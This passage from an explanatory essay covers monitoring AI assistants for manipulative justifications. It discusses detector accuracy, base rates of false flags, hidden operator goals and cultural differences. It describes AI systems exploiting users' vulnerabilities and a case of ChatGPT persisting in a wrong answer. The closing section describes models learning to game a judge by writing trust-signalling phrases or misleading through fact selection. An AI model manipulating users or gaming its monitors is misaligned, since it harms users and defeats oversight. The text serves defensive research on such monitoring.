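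Human labels aren't a neutral standard for correcting all this. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about who committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or a framing introduced early. Taken together, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. That figure may be somewhat high because the study kept only versions that had already swayed at least one language model. No single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own. Raters who label examples for a judge should at least restate each reply bluntly before deciding whether it is fair.

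### When only the transcript is available

A monitor reads finished conversations, so it can't raise an objection or remove a hidden instruction to see what changes. Most users never raise a decisive objection, and without one, an assistant that would have conceded looks much like one that wouldn't. The monitor can still find unanswered questions, contradictions between the assistant's replies, and views the assistant wrongly attributed to the user. If it has the product sheet, it can also look for important facts the assistant left out.

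Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. From the reply alone, the detectors were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. LLM judges without this training averaged at most 62 per cent. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, so a detector trained on financial worries might not recognise pressure on someone who is lonely.

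It was harder to tell whether the operator was responsible. Models sometimes push an option without being told to, and operators can instruct them to look neutral. Detectors trained only on openly stated goals had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, when tested on assistants told to hide their goal. Training on several styles of instruction raised the AUC to 0.84. A transcript can therefore justify asking the operator for its instructions, but it is weak grounds for an accusation.

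Developers can recover some of what a monitor loses by copying a flagged conversation up to the suspicious reply, making a sound challenge and an unsound one, and comparing the results. An outside auditor can do the same with a public assistant by retyping the user's messages, although the company may have changed the model by then.

### What users' reactions add

Users sometimes challenge a model's answers themselves. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to look for a cause in ChatGPT's replies. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, and each time the user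 questioned this, it repeated its answer and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

If eristic justifications were also twice as common when the user is unhappy, the risk would still be small, at about 1 in 100 of those conversations compared with 1 in 200 otherwise. A user's bad mood is a reason to read a conversation sooner but, as with Ruth's impatience, it doesn't show who is at fault.

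A good mood is even less informative, since people may not notice manipulation. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated AI advisers with a hidden objective as helpful, even though those advisers raised their odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold.

What users say is more useful to a monitor than how they feel. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) sorts reactions to a manipulative assistant into types. Some users reply only "okay" or "sure". Others question its reasoning, ask whether it is being manipulative, or tell it to drop a line of argument. When a user points out a gap in the reasoning, the monitor can check whether the next reply fills it. The monitor should not count a short "okay" for or against the assistant.

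### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 1 in 200 justifications is eristic, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. These figures are assumptions, and the real proportion is unknown. Out of 10,000 justifications, the monitor would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eristic | 45 | 5 |
| Not eristic | 498 | 9,452 |

Only 45 of 543 flags are right, or about 8 per cent. In general, if *π* is the proportion of justifications that are eristic, *r* is the share of them the monitor catches and *f* is the share of the others it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is

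*πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

For half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent. Catching more of the eristic cases would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 50, only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to performance in daily use. Jiang and colleagues tested their detectors on sets in which half the examples were positive. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 79 per cent of exploitative replies and 79 per cent of non-exploitative ones, and 1 in 20 replies that push an option is exploitative. Only about 17 per cent of the replies it flags would then be exploitative.

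A second check can raise the share of correct flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another test with the same error rates, but independent errors, examined the 543 flagged cases. About 41 true cases and 25 false ones would remain, so 62 per cent of the flags would be right. If the second test instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 249 false cases would remain and 14 per cent of the flags would be right. A second LLM judge could easily repeat that many. Restarting the conversation and challenging the assistant is a better second check, because it produces new evidence.

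With 8 per cent of flags correct, blocking every flagged reply would suppress about 11 acceptable replies for each eristic one. A flag alone justifies a second check, or an action that does little harm if the flag is wrong. For example, the software could have the assistant add to its reply what would change its recommendation. Maria would then learn that selling early is a reason against choosing the fixed rate, and a user who had received fair advice would lose a few seconds. If many flags involve one product, the developer has a reason to run the full evaluation.

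A confirmed case would justify correcting the advice and telling the user, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone broke the law. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### Requested advocacy and cultural differences

False alarms will cluster in conversations where the user asked for one-sided writing, such as a debate speech or a cover letter. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 conversations contain such a request and the monitor flags 40 per cent of them. That produces 120 false alarms, nearly three times the number of eristic justifications it catches. The monitor should identify what the user asked for before it evaluates the reply, and exempt replies to these requests. The exemption should depend on the user's request, not on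 the operator's hidden instructions, and should end when the user asks whether the argument is true.

People also differ in what they consider a reasonable reply. Alnasser and colleagues warn that their questions and categories are in English and come largely from Western conversation, while norms of politeness and deference vary across cultures. One rater might find a reply evasive because it refers someone to a doctor or a religious authority, while another might find it properly modest. The effects of persuasion also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain and the United States, and found a significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on the advice in 22 of 24 comparisons.

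Some standards apply across countries. The earlier experiments on fallacies found similar patterns in several countries, and misquoting a source is an error in any of them. The practical solution is to have local raters label examples in each language, and to report the false alarm rate for each group of users. If a monitor flags 4 per cent of acceptable replies in English and 12 per cent in Hindi, the developer should fix the monitor before drawing any conclusions about the Hindi replies.

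### Training a model to pass

Developers who have a score will be tempted to train on it. Howe and Carroll warn, citing earlier work, that rewarding or penalising how trustworthy a chain of thought looks can teach a model to hide the problem. The same could happen with replies to users. If a judge gives credit for phrases such as "that could change my answer", a model can learn to write them without ever changing an answer. If the judge penalises claims of urgency, the model can drop "this rate ends on Friday" and mislead through its selection of facts instead. The score then improves, but Maria gets the same bad advice and the monitor no longer catches it.

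OpenAI seems to have had a similar worry about users' moods. Sheahan says the company uses moods to find conversations worth inspecting and doesn't optimise for them. A model trained to keep users happy could do so by agreeing with them.

Training on outcomes, as with the Holistic dataset, is less risky than training on appearances, because polite wording alone earns no reward. A model could still learn to recognise the kinds of objection used in training, so developers should keep some tests out of training. These tests should use new objections, different subjects and a judge that wasn't used to assign rewards.

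Suppose that after training, the rate of rule breaches falls from 20 to 4 per 100 replies. If the gap between the model's acceptance rates for sound and unsound objections on the unseen tests rises from 10 points to 50, the model has probably become more responsive to reasons. If the gap stays at 10, the model has mainly learned what the judge penalizes, and the developer should not treat the lower breach rate as evidence of good faith. If the developer uses the unseen tests to choose among many versions of the model, some versions will pass by luck, so the final check needs fresh objections.
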